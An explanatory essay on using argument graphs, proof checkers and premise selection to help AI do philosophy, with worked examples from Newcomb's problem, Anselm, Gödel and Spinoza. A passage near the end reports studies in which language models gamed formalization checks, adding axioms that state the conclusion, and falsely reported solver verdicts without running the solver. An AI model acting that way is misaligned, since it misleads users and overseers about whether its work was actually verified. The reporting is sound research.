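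The first person then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognize it (*i₂*). This attacks *a*, and nothing attacks it in return. The computation now runs as follows:

1. F(∅) = {*i₂*}, since only *i₂* has no attacker.
2. F({*i₂*}) = {*i₁*, *i₂*}, since the only attacker of *i₁* is *a*, and *i₂* attacks *a*.
3. F({*i₁*, *i₂*}) = {*i₁*, *i₂*}, so the computation stops.

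The grounded extension is a cautious choice, since it accepts neither side of an even standoff. Other rules, called *semantics*, allow several acceptable sets. A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. A *complete* extension is an admissible set that includes everything it defends, and a *semi-stable* extension is a complete one that leaves as few arguments as possible neither accepted nor attacked. A user of these rules can ask whether an argument belongs to at least one such set or to all of them. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011) lists how hard these questions are:

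| Semantics | Is the argument in at least one set? | Is it in every set? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded (only one set) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

A problem that takes polynomial time remains manageable as the graph grows. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a proposed counterexample. The two classes with a subscript 2 appear to be harder, because checking a proposed solution or counterexample can also be difficult. For example, to show that some preferred extension omits an argument, one must find an admissible set that omits it and then show that no larger admissible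 set contains that set.

These difficulties do not arise in some kinds of graph, including graphs with no cycles, graphs with no cycles of even length and graphs in which every attack is mutual. Philosophical debates will seldom produce such graphs, because two arguments for incompatible conclusions attack each other, which makes a cycle of length two, while most objections attack in one direction only. The grounded extension is therefore a practical choice for a large record of arguments, since a program can recompute it whenever someone adds an argument.

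### A graph of Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to decision theory in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969). The predictor first fills an opaque box or leaves it empty. The player then takes either that box alone or both it and a transparent box holding $1,000.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
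|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's predictor is almost always right. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also considers one that is right 75% of the time. The dispute is the same with the 75% predictor, and the numbers are easier to follow.

**The expected-value argument (E).** A player who takes one box has a 75% chance of finding the million, so that choice is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 on average. A player who takes both has a 25% chance of $1,001,000 and a 75% chance of $1,000, which averages $251,000. A rational player chooses the option with the higher average, so the player should take one box.

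**The sign objection (E′).** These averages use the probability of the million *given* each choice, which reflects what the choice is evidence for, not what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence that the next will also land heads but has no effect on it. Taking one box is likewise evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there.

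In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells present the **dominance argument (D)**, which has two premises. One option *causally dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world and the player knows that the choice doesn't affect which state is actual. The first premise is that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated option. The second is that taking both boxes causally dominates taking one, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The player should therefore take both.

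**The Frustrater objection (D′).** Spencer and Wells think that taking both boxes is right but that the first premise is false. In their Frustrater case, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put $100 in B if it predicted A, $100 in A if it predicted B, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so a causal calculation values at least one of them at $50 or more and never recommends the envelope. Yet an agent who reaches for either box should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells conclude that the envelope is the rational choice. The case is a counterexample to the rule of maximizing causal expected value, and they adapt it to refute the weaker dominance principle.

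**The policy argument (P).** Suppose the player could have chosen how to respond before the predictor acted. The averages would again be $750,000 and $251,000, but this time the player's policy could influence the prediction, unless the predictor relied on something older than the policy, such as the player's DNA. The best policy is to take one box. If a rational player acts on the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, the player should now take one box.

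**The disposition objection (P′).** Causal decision theorists can agree that it is rational to become the kind of person who takes one box. But they hold that taking one box is still irrational once the boxes are in place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Each objection attacks its own argument. Arguments with incompatible conclusions also attack each other, so D and E attack each other, as do D and P. Without the objections, the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, {E, P} and {D}. Professional philosophers are divided in the same way. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

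With the objections included, F(∅) = {E′, D′, P′}, and a second application of F adds nothing. All three original arguments fail, so the graph supports neither choice. This result depends on how much of the debate has been recorded, and nobody has yet entered a reply to any objection.

Spencer and Wells replace the argument they refute with a guidance argument (G). It replaces the dominance principle with one that links rational choice to guidance and to *actual value*, the value of the outcome that an option would really produce. G concludes that the player should take both boxes, so it and the two arguments for one box attack each other. The first round again accepts E′, D′ and P′. The second round adds G, because E′ and P′ defeat its only attackers, so the accepted arguments now support taking both boxes.

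### Recording how premises support a conclusion

Dung's framework represents both the Frustrater objection and the disposition objection as arrows pointing at an argument. But the Frustrater objection attacks a premise, which a defender can replace. Someone who raises the disposition objection accepts that the one-box policy is best but denies that this makes the act rational, so a new argument for the policy would not answer them. To choose what to work on next, a system needs a record of which part of an argument each objection attacks.

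Pensatura, a system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building, records this information. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes how each argument lists its premises and a separate claim about how they jointly support the conclusion. This support claim can have its own grounds and objections. In the policy argument, the premise would be that taking one box is the best policy to adopt in advance, and the conclusion would be that taking one box now is rational. The support claim would be that acting on the best advance policy is always rational. The disposition objection would target this support claim, not the premise.

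In this structure, when someone gives grounds for a support claim, a critic can ask what connects those grounds to the claim, and then ask the same about each new connection. The record can hold as many layers as the debate requires, but someone still has to decide when adding more is no longer worth the effort.

Pensatura coordinates AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an answer, and it keeps the results so they can be used or challenged in later inquiries. When it records an interpretation of another author, it preserves the source and rival readings, and it separates what the author argued from later improvements. The makers report a working prototype that also checks formalized arguments in Lean and has some ability to assess probabilities. The prototype covers philosophical questions about AI research, though they intend it to become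 general. One of Clay's examples is a laboratory deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests used to assess it.

The prototype uses about 2 billion tokens a day, and Clay expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in their whole Navier–Stokes effort, although Clay's figure may also include text that the models read. OpenAI could check the proof to tell whether its effort had succeeded, but Clay is still asking philosophers to help work out when a system like Pensatura would count as a success.

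Justin Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls the project an interesting experiment but doubts its conception of philosophy as inquiry that aims at answers. Weinberg also worries about a drive towards "philosophical efficiency" and about what the technology might one day replace. A system that delivers answers on demand could help a laboratory make a decision and still leave out much of what philosophers value, such as coming to understand why a question is hard.

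A related reason for caution about making arguments the basic units of a graph is that a position can be worth keeping even when its original arguments are weak. In *Arguments in Philosophy* (The Sooty Empiric, 2023), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright points out that many philosophers could not say offhand what Plato's argument for the forms was, or Bentham's for utilitarianism. Bright thinks that stating these positions was the important contribution, and that some of the original arguments would not impress anyone today. Much later, W. V. Quine gave a stronger defence of Platonism about abstract objects, and John Harsanyi gave one of utilitarianism. A search that dropped a position once all its recorded arguments had failed would have discarded both too early. It is safer to store positions separately from arguments and let a position stay open while it has no successful defence.

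### Accepted claims can come open again

Once a goal in an AND/OR graph is proved, it stays proved whatever the prover discovers later, so the prover can stop looking for other proofs of it and work on other goals. In an argument graph, however, a new argument can overturn an earlier result. Dung's definitions assume a fixed set of arguments, and in the quarrel about negotiations a single new remark changed the outcome.

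The same thing can happen in the Newcomb graph. The dominance argument and the guidance argument both rely on the premise that the player's choice cannot affect the opaque box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine a challenge to this premise. A predictor might work by simulating the player, and the simulated player would have the same experiences as the real one. Someone facing the boxes should then consider that they might be the simulation, in which case choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If the player gives each possibility a probability of one half, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even on a purely causal calculation.

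Call this the simulation objection (S). It attacks D and G, and it also attacks the sign objection, E′, which assumes that the choice is only a sign of what is in the box. The computation now gives:

1. F(∅) = {D′, P′, S}.
2. F({D′, P′, S}) = {D′, P′, S, E}, because S defeats E′ and G, and D′ defeats D.
3. A third application adds nothing.

One new argument has changed the recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one, and a further objection could change it back. William MacAskill observes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor need not simulate anyone. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If that objection defeats S, the sign objection and the guidance argument hold again, and the recommendation is again to take both boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest in reply that a player should perhaps identify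 with any prediction that is bound to match the player's own choice, whether or not the predictor runs a simulation.

The simulation objection also raises the question of how to assign probabilities when a person might exist in several copies, but a search can safely skip it. To model the 75% predictor, suppose it flips a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the player and predicts whatever the simulation chooses. Philosophers disagree about the player's chance of being the simulation, and the two main views put it at one quarter and one third. But if a simulated player cares how much the real one receives, causal reasoning favours one box whenever that chance exceeds about one in a thousand. Both estimates are far above that threshold, so settling the dispute would not change the recommendation.

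More computing cannot guarantee that a debate will stay closed. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) studies debates with infinitely many arguments in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them all. If an argument belongs to the grounded extension, a program can confirm this after finitely many steps. If it doesn't, the program may run forever without finding out. A program can also confirm in finite time that an argument belongs to no preferred extension, but it cannot in general confirm that an argument belongs to at least one. Philosophical debates don't meet even the starting assumption, because nobody can list every objection that someone might raise against a premise, so a search can show only that an argument has survived the objections recorded so far.

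### Subgoals that share a principle

The rule for estimating the work a plan requires adds up the estimates for its subgoals, which makes sense if work on one subgoal doesn't affect the others. Philosophers often work in a way that doesn't meet this condition. In *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, they adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone might reject a principle because it conflicts with a strong judgement about a case, or give up a judgement to keep an attractive principle.

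Decision theory shows how closely the parts of a debate depend on one another. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare Newcomb's problem with the *smoking lesion*, a case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Because smoking is still evidence of cancer, evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, while causal decision theory permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends one box in Newcomb's problem and also permits smoking. Their proposal, functional decision theory, is close to the policy argument. It tells agents to choose as if they were setting the output of their own decision procedure wherever it occurs, including inside an accurate prediction of them.

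MacAskill's case against functional decision theory is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. Long ago, a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted Right, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because an agent whose procedure outputs Left will almost never face a bomb and will save $100. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the agent can see the bomb. A defender can reply that the agent is in the one case in a trillion trillion where a very good policy turns out badly.

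| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Smoke | Right |
| Evidential | One box | Do not smoke | Right |
| Functional | One box | Smoke | Left |

Many people find it natural to take one box, smoke and choose Right, but no theory in the table gives all three verdicts. Someone with those judgements must give up at least one of them or look for a fourth theory. Suppose an AI system plans to defend evidential decision theory and makes each verdict a subgoal. After finishing its defence of taking one box, it finds the theory's verdict on smoking too implausible and revises the theory to permit smoking. The revised theory may no longer recommend taking one box, so that defence may be wasted.

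A milder version of this problem arises in provers when two goals share an unknown, so Reap and Aristotle keep such goals on the same branch. In the table, the shared unknown is the decision theory, and every verdict depends on it. A philosophical search that followed the same rule could rarely split its goals into separate branches.

### When the question changes

Sometimes the best move is to replace the question with a variant of it. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the second box is also transparent, and the player can see that it is full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that causal and evidential reasoners both take both boxes, since they are choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time will anticipate this and usually leave the box empty, so such players win only $11,000 on average.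 The expected-value argument and the policy argument, which agree about the original problem, disagree about this variant.

The paper attributes the difference to two changes that the phrase "choosing a policy" combines. The player must evaluate a rule for deciding instead of a single decision, and must also ignore what they have observed. The question of whether to choose acts or policies therefore becomes two questions, one about each change. The second is more surprising because it involves a rational agent setting aside evidence.

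The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* changes the subject further by treating the appeal of the one-box policy as a reason to cooperate with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. The practical recommendations remain the same, but a search based on this proposal would have to look for arguments about whether people are bound by plans they never actually made. The earlier expected-value calculations would have little bearing on that question.

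In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis describes philosophy as mainly reformulation, the search for a set of concepts that divides a subject into parts people can study separately. Physics and psychology, for example, grew out of philosophy once someone found workable boundaries for them. On this view, philosophers are looking for a good decomposition, whereas LEVER and similar provers use decomposition to reach a fixed goal. Ruthenis suggests that philosophers search partly by trying divisions almost at random and discarding those that fail, with some unknown heuristics narrowing the choice.

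Ruthenis also treats lasting disagreement as a sign that nobody has found the right concepts. This could help guide a search, since a debate that has gone on for decades might need a new question before another objection. But the sign is unreliable. People may also keep disagreeing because they value different things, and they may all agree on a poor set of concepts.

### Partial repairs

An argument graph can handle some of these problems if it stores more information than a prover needs. The simplest addition is a provisional status. The system marks a claim as accepted on the arguments recorded by a certain date, rather than as proved, and notes which other claims depend on it. When an objection arrives, the system recomputes the status of the affected claims. It should also keep abandoned branches, since a later objection may revive them, as S revived the expected-value argument.

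A provisional status does not show whether a claim has no objections because it is strong or because nobody has looked hard enough. The system can record how much effort went into finding objections, but even long scrutiny may miss an important one. For example, philosophers examined the causal premise at length after Nozick's paper, but the earliest discussion of the simulation idea that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite dates from 2005, 36 years after that paper.

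Versioned claims help with revision. The dominance principle has a history that a graph could store, and Spencer and Wells go through it in order:

1. The first version forbids choosing any option that does worse in every state. It fails in the case of an extortionist who will smash a driver's windshield unless the driver pays $10. Whether or not the windshield ends up broken, not paying leaves the driver $10 better off, yet paying is plainly sensible because it prevents damage that would cost $1,000 to repair.
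2. The second version applies only when the agent has no influence over the state. It handles the extortionist correctly, but Spencer and Wells reject it because of cases like the Frustrater.
3. The third version is their principle about guidance and actual value.

If each objection points to a particular version, the Frustrater objection doesn't automatically count against the third, and a critic can still cite the second without confusion. Someone must still judge whether an old objection applies to a new version. A long series of versions may also be a warning, because a philosophical principle can survive every known counterexample through repairs that explain nothing new. Ruthenis describes a similar case in chemistry. Early chemists thought burning released a substance called phlogiston, and to fit the experiments, they had to give it positive weight in some materials and negative weight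 in metals.

When claims depend on one another, a system can search over whole positions, scoring each combination of a theory and its verdicts. This respects reflective equilibrium, but each yes-or-no judgement doubles the number of combinations, so twenty judgements give more than a million positions. The system could develop only a few of them and might miss the best one.

A reformulated question can start a new graph, linked to the old one by an explicit claim that answering the new question would settle the old one. This claim is open to objection, just as Pensatura's support claims are. For example, a causal decision theorist could accept everything the commitment view implies about loyalty to one's past self and still ask which choice is rational now.

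## What a proof checker can settle in a philosophical argument

If someone writes the premises and conclusion of a philosophical argument in formal logic, a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows, and no later discovery will change that. Logicians call an argument *valid* if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false, and *sound* if its premises are also true. A formal proof shows that an argument is valid, while a *countermodel* shows that an argument is invalid by describing a situation, often a tiny one, in which every premise holds and the conclusion fails. Neither a proof nor a countermodel shows whether the premises are true.

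Pensatura uses Lean for this kind of check, but philosophers were using provers long before language models could write formal proofs. *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) describes how Fitelson and Zalta applied Prover9 to Zalta's theory of situations and possible worlds in 2007. They found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that an earlier paper had left as an exercise.

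### Anselm's argument from one premise

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, and that this thing must exist, because otherwise one could conceive of something greater. Oppenheimer and Zalta reconstructed the argument in 1991 with three premises:

- *Connectedness*: of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
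- *Conceivability*: there is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable.
- *Greatness*: if that thing does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

In their logic, "there is" also covers things that people merely think about, and existence is a further property that only some things have. Connectedness ensures that at most one thing fits Anselm's description, so we can speak of *the* thing than which nothing greater is conceivable.

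When Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to Prover9, it found a proof that used Greatness but neither of the other premises. This led them to the one-premise argument in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011). If *d* stands for the thing Anselm describes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose *d* does not exist.
2. By Greatness, something conceivable is greater than *d*.
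3. A simple statement about *d*, such as "this is greater than *d*", can be true only if there is such a thing as *d*. So there is.
4. It follows that *d* fits its own description and nothing conceivable is greater than it. This contradicts step 2, so *d* exists.

In this logic, Greatness now implies Conceivability, so the shorter list of premises leaves no less to doubt. If there were no such thing as *d*, it would be true that *d* does not exist and false that anything is greater than *d*, so Greatness would be false. A sceptic about either claim should therefore be equally sceptical about the other.

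Oppenheimer and Zalta later withdrew part of the result. *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (Oppenheimer and Zalta 2017) explains that Prover9 has no notation for "the thing such that", so they had to paraphrase it, and their paraphrase made the proof too easy. For example, they introduced God as a named object in the input, and Prover9 treats every name as standing for something. The 1991 argument introduced the name only after proving that something fits the description. P. Garbacz had pointed out some of these faults in 2012. With a better encoding, Prover9 needs all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid, but it isn't the proof that Prover9 found.

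The trouble came from the translation into formal logic; Prover9 made no logical mistake. Phrases beginning with "the" are hard to translate. Rushby, in *Computational Metaphysics*, gives the standard example, "The present King of France is bald". Since France has no king, a logician must decide whether to count the sentence as true, false or inadmissible. A similar decision about Anselm's argument affected which premises appeared redundant.

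### Gödel's axioms

Kurt Gödel's argument, from a 1970 manuscript, uses *modal* logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Its basic notion is a *positive* property, roughly one that a perfect being would have. A being is Godlike if it has every positive property. The axioms include the claims that, for every property, either it or its negation is positive but not both, that positive properties are necessarily positive, and that necessary existence is positive. Gödel concluded that a Godlike being necessarily exists.

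Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo prepared Gödel's argument for God's existence for automated provers in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). That year, the prover LEO-II found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Gödel's own axioms, according to *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023).

The problem is that Gödel defined a thing's essence as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties, but did not require the thing to have the essence itself. Nothing could be a round square, so it is trivially true that any round square would have every other property. Being a round square therefore counts as an essence of everything. For Gödel, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must have an instance. Since there cannot be a round square, nothing can exist necessarily. This contradicts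 the axioms, which make necessary existence a positive property and imply that every positive property could have an instance. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument requires a thing to have its own essence and is consistent.

Scott's version still implies that everything true is necessarily true, a consequence known as *modal collapse* that few people want. Suppose it is raining in Paris. Then everything, including the Godlike being, has the property of being such that it is raining in Paris. This property must be positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive and the Godlike being would have that instead. Positive properties are positive in every possible world, and every possible world contains a Godlike being. In every possible world, then, a Godlike being has this property, so it is raining in Paris. The same reasoning applies to any truth, including truths about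 what people choose to do, so nothing could have happened differently.

A recent dispute shows how a checker can narrow a disagreement. Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that modal collapse is unavoidable if the positive properties form an *ultrafilter* generated by God, meaning a consistent selection of properties that includes exactly one of each property and its negation. Benzmüller replied in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) with a countermodel that has two possible worlds and a single individual, which exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the ones the individual has there. They form an ultrafilter, and the individual is Godlike. But if it rains in only one of the worlds, the rain there is not necessary, so modal collapse fails.

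Benzmüller also proved that, given the ultrafilter conditions, modal collapse holds if and only if positive properties are necessarily positive. Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, verified both results. Benzmüller grants that Odifreddi and Gomes would be right about Gödel's positive properties if "ultrafilter" meant a selection that is the same in every world. The remaining dispute is whether the definition of "ultrafilter" should include that condition.

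There are several ways to avoid the collapse. One is to drop the axiom that positive properties are necessarily positive. Another, proposed by Kovač, is to keep Gödel's axioms but not count "being such that it is raining" as a property. A checker can confirm that each approach works, but it can't show which is preferable. Benzmüller also leaves open whether anyone can justify the premise that a Godlike being is possible without already assuming that one exists.

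### How these results prune a search

In ordinary formal logic, adding premises never invalidates a proof, so one result can settle many cases. A countermodel to an argument also defeats every argument for the same conclusion from a subset of its premises. An inconsistency proof rules out every position that includes the conflicting premises. If a system must decide which of 20 principles to accept, a proof that four of them conflict eliminates 65,536 of the roughly one million combinations, and a proof that two conflict eliminates 262,144.

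Looking for inconsistencies early makes sense, because anything follows from inconsistent premises. A prover can derive from Gödel's original axioms both that a Godlike being exists and that none does. A system that favoured premises with many provable consequences would therefore rate those axioms highly.

*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (Nakamura 2026) uses countermodels to test an argument in Spinoza's *Ethics*. Spinoza held that two substances cannot share an attribute (a basic nature such as thought or physical extension). Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that Spinoza's reasoning could at most show that two substances cannot share *all* their attributes. Michael Della Rocca responded in 2008 that the full claim follows from the principle of sufficient reason, on which every fact has an explanation. He argued that something must explain why two substances are distinct, and that only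 a difference in attributes could do so.

Nakamura expressed Della Rocca's idea as an axiom that any two distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. A short Lean proof derives Bennett's weaker claim from this axiom. A countermodel with four elements shows that Spinoza's full claim does not follow. In it, one substance has thought and extension and the other has only thought, so they differ in one attribute but share another. The countermodel also indicates that a better premise would have to exclude substances whose attributes partly overlap.

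This settles less of the debate than it might appear to. Nakamura's countermodel satisfies the definitions and the new axiom but not Spinoza's full list of axioms, partly because it has no separate category for attributes. Nakamura expects a more faithful countermodel to give the same result but hasn't built one. Della Rocca also has a stronger version of the principle, which nobody has found a useful way to formalize. An obvious attempt is to require that any two distinct things differ in some property. Lean can prove this without any axiom, because only the first thing has the property of being identical to the first thing, so the requirement adds nothing to the argument.

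Automatic tools can also fail both to prove a claim and to refute it. Gödel's axiom about combining positive properties covers two properties at a time, with a marginal note extending it to any number. Without the note, provers could not derive that a Godlike being is possible, and Nitpick, the program that searches for countermodels in Isabelle, found none. Benzmüller explains that the claim does not follow, but that every countermodel is infinite and Nitpick examines only finite ones. Abandoning the branch after a time limit would have left open whether the claim was false or merely difficult to prove. Benzmüller settled the question with an explicit infinite countermodel.

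### Choosing what to give up

An inconsistency proof shows that we must reject at least one premise, but not which one. Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people, has many such results. One example involves three populations, where a number represents how well each person's life goes and a number above zero means that the life is worth living.

| Population | People | Total |
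|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at level 100 | 100,000 |
| B | The same 1,000 at level 101, plus 99,000 at level 1 | 200,000 |
| C | The people in B, all at level 3 | 300,000 |

Four principles seem plausible:

1. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living improves an outcome, so B is better than A.
2. If two populations have the same size, one with a higher total and perfect equality is better, so C is better than B.
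3. A very happy population is better than a much larger one whose members' lives are barely worth living, so A is better than C.
4. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

The first two principles and the fourth imply that C is better than A, and the third implies the opposite. Removing any one of the four restores consistency, so the result gives these options:

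| Give up | What one then accepts if the other three hold |
|---|---|
| Principle 1 | B is worse than A, although A's members are all better off in B and the extra lives are worth living |
| Principle 2 | B is better than C, although C has a higher total and perfect equality |
| Principle 3 | C is better than A, which is an instance of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion |
| Principle 4 | Each population is better than one of the others and worse than another, in a circle |

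Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes theorems with this circular structure and concludes that no objective function, the quantity an AI system is built to maximize, could satisfy all the theorems' principles. A search can record these options as four branches and mark the combination of all four principles as closed. To choose among the branches, someone has to judge which consequence is least bad, and people disagree about that.

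The list of options is complete only for one way of writing the principles. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, which encodes the repugnant conclusion in Isabelle, distinguishes "better than" as a relation between possible worlds from "better than" as a relation between statements about them. It presents this distinction as a less extreme solution than giving up transitivity. A checker would not find such an option by itself, because someone first has to notice that a premise can mean two things.

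### Translating prose into logic

Language models have greatly reduced the work of formalization. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), two models wrote 85,472 lines of formal mathematics in 24 active days, covering the 39 sections of a textbook on point-set topology. Models also help formalize philosophical arguments. Claude supported the formal work in Benzmüller's reply to Odifreddi and Gomes. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) describes another study of Gödel's argument, whose author developed the Lean version in continuous interaction with Claude and then checked every claim. In both cases an expert took responsibility for the translation into formal logic.

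Most philosophical texts lack the exact definitions found in a topology textbook. Spinoza wrote that there cannot be two substances "of the same nature or attribute", and his word for "or", the Latin *sive*, can introduce either a synonym or an alternative. Nakamura had to choose, and treated "nature" and "attribute" as equivalent. If they are alternatives, Spinoza's proposition contains two claims, and Nakamura's countermodel may refute the derivation of only one.

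A file that Lean accepts can still misstate the argument. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 short logic problems in English. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and prove or disprove a conclusion, or report that neither was possible. When a model translated and proved in one pass, Lean accepted 87–99% of the files. Under the ordinary instructions, the answers in accepted files were right 85–87% of the time on one set of problems and 70–72% on the other. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically distorted premises to make a proof succeed.

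Locking the translation before the model began the proof lowered accuracy to between 59% and 76%. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 cases over 909 attempts. More than half of the added axioms that Kim and colleagues classified simply stated the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it mistranslated premises at the earlier stage. In one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain interpretation of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", then adopted that interpretation. A program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the two versions of the file, but this comparison doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations. Another model used as a judge did not reliably catch errors of meaning. These were short puzzles with answer keys, so contested philosophical prose is likely to be harder.

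One remedy is to derive a sentence's possible readings without a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) does this with a hand-built English grammar, then uses a logic solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of those readings. The program gives no verdict when the grammar cannot handle a sentence, but the verdicts it did give were almost always right. Models repaired 4.8% of rejected formulas without its feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they could see the closest acceptable reading.

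Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. For instance, "Everything has a cause" can mean that each thing has some cause or that a single thing causes everything, and an argument for a first cause may be valid on only one of these readings. FOL-Proof covers only a basic form of logic that cannot express identity or necessity. It therefore doesn't cover Oppenheimer and Zalta's reconstruction of Anselm's argument, which needs identity, or Gödel's argument, which needs necessity.

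Other mistakes come from how people and models use the checker. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested models that translate legal texts into logic. The models invented axioms, such as assumptions about harm, and reported solver verdicts without running the solver. The rate of these false reports ranged from 15.3% for a GPT model to 52.5% for a Qwen model. A separate program that runs the solver and records its output would prevent the false reports. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracts moral dilemmas from texts and encodes them for a solver. It is instructed to make the two duties in each dilemma contradict each other where possible, so a contradiction the solver finds may come from the instructions rather than the text.

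People can mislead readers in the same way. An early draft of Nakamura's project included a Lean theorem named as a proof that Spinoza's proposition could not be derived from Della Rocca's principle. The theorem stated only "True", so Lean accepted it. Nakamura replaced it with the countermodels.

### Are formal fields the best place to begin?

Strohmaier's list of promising areas includes decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. Both fields state many of their claims precisely, which removes much of the difficulty of translating them into formal language. A system can test thousands of proposed principles for consistency and get reliable answers, which it can't do with arguments about consciousness.

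The main disputes in these fields, however, are often about questions a proof checker can't settle. A program can verify the causal calculations in Spencer and Wells's Frustrater case, but not the judgement that taking the envelope is rational. It is also of little help with the central question in Newcomb's problem, since both sides already accept the arithmetic.

Formal epistemology has a similar division. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't, and treats 60 cents as a fair price for a bet on either outcome that pays $1 if it wins. That person would pay $1.20 for both bets and receive $1 whether or not it rains. A checker can confirm the theorem that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss of this kind. Philosophers still disagree about whether this shows that the beliefs are irrational or only that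 acting on them would be expensive.

A question suits a proof checker when people disagree about what follows from stated premises. By this standard, a dispute about a seventeenth-century argument can be a better place to start than Newcomb's problem. The clearest successes so far, on arguments by Anselm, Gödel and Spinoza, are also in metaphysics and the philosophy of religion rather than decision theory or formal epistemology. Formal fields are still a good place to test the tools, because errors there are easier to detect.

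A system rewarded for results that a checker accepts could produce endless consistent variants of Gödel's axioms and never address whether a Godlike being is possible. Inconsistency proofs and countermodels are more useful for ruling out lines of argument than for ranking the ones that remain.

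## Choosing which premises and considerations to bring in

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but the prover has to find those premises first. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, holds well over a hundred thousand definitions and theorems, and a typical proof uses about a dozen. *Premise selection* means picking the few that are likely to help with a given goal. Philosophers do something similar when they decide which arguments, cases and distinctions from a large literature bear on a question.

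### From a goal to a shortlist

Most recent selectors use an *embedding* model, which converts a text into a list of numbers. Its training aims to give similar lists to a goal and to the theorems that help prove it. Selection then takes up to four steps:

1. **Embed.** The model converts every library statement in advance, and converts the goal when the prover asks for help.
2. **Retrieve.** A program compares the goal's list with every library statement's list and keeps the closest matches, often a few dozen.
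3. **Rerank.** A slower model reads the goal together with each match and scores the pair.
4. **Pass on.** The prover receives the best few. Reap, for example, gets eight for each proof state.

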